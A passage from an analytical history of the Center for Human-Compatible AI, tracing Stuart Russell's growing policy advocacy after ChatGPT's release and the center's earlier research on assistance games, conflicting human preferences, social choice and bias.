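Some did policy work alongside their research. Abbeel and Dragan co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in October 2023. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, co-wrote a brief to the US Supreme Court on social media algorithms, and the doctoral student Micah Carroll joined a Berkeley program on AI policy. The work of Mark Nitzberg, who runs both CHAI and IASEAI, changed more, but he was an executive director throughout.

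Russell's public activity grew sharply. His progress report includes a selection of 37 articles and interviews, 14 from the year before the pause letter and 23 from the ten weeks after it. According to the report, he also gave hundreds of talks and interviews in the year to April 2023. The phrase "from research to advocacy" fits how he spent his time much better than what the group produced.

### Why Russell campaigned more

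Russell gave a reason in the May 2023 report, calling the release of ChatGPT "a turning point" and an opportunity for CHAI to pay more attention to regulation. The center had discussed policy as a hypothetical for years, he wrote, and "it is now becoming a reality".

The dates support this explanation. The report gives dates for 17 meetings with policymakers or speeches to them between January and May 2023, including meetings at the British Foreign Office and the US State Department. Eight took place before FLI published the pause letter. IASEAI didn't exist for another year and a half, so it can't have caused this activity.

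CHAI had also advised governments before ChatGPT. CHAI (2020) listed this among the center's activities, along with outreach to general audiences, and CHAI (2022) repeated the passage almost word for word. Both mention autonomous weapons, the future of employment, and public health. After ChatGPT's release, governments were much more interested in the advice.

The research could continue while Russell traveled and gave interviews because students and colleagues did most of the technical work. They were already doing most of it in 2019, so this division of labor doesn't explain why he started campaigning more.

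Russell might also have lost confidence in the technical route. In July 2023 he told the Senate that assistance games were far from ready for use in deployed systems, and the following year he put his name to a different approach to proof. But in 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, cited his earlier argument that assistance games "could form the core of a solution" to controlling superintelligent AI. Researchers tend to be hopeful about their own work, but this group had also just made assistance games work on a far larger scale than before. When Russell expressed regret in 2026 about the word "alignment", he was not rejecting assistance games. He seems to have doubted the value of the research much less than its chances of being ready in time.

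### Ethics in the technical work

Researchers in the program were studying conflicts between people's preferences long before the coalition formed. In 2017, Andrew Critch and Russell wrote *Servant of Many Masters*, about a machine that serves several people. In 2020, two papers extended assistance games to several people with different preferences, and Rachel Freedman studied how to handle conflicting preferences in kidney exchanges, which match donors with patients.

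Combining preferences is difficult even when a machine knows all of them. Suppose three people rank three possible chatbot answers. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

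Social choice theory studies such problems. In April 2024, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, including Russell, posted a paper arguing that it should guide how developers use feedback from people who disagree. IASEAI's steering committee began work the following month.

Bias, a more typical subject of AI ethics, also appeared early. CHAI's list includes a 2018 paper on bias in automated decisions, a 2019 paper on the social cost of people adapting their behavior to classifiers, and a January 2023 paper on fairness in sequences of decisions. In September 2022, a workshop on the ethical design of AI accompanied the one on provable safety. Its participants discussed ethical principles and governance, while the other group worked on how to build systems that could follow those principles.

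There is little sign that the coalition strengthened these themes. None of the nine technical papers Russell first released in 2025 mentions fairness, bias or conflicting preferences in its title. However, a project inspired by IASEAI's founding could easily take more than a year to produce a paper.
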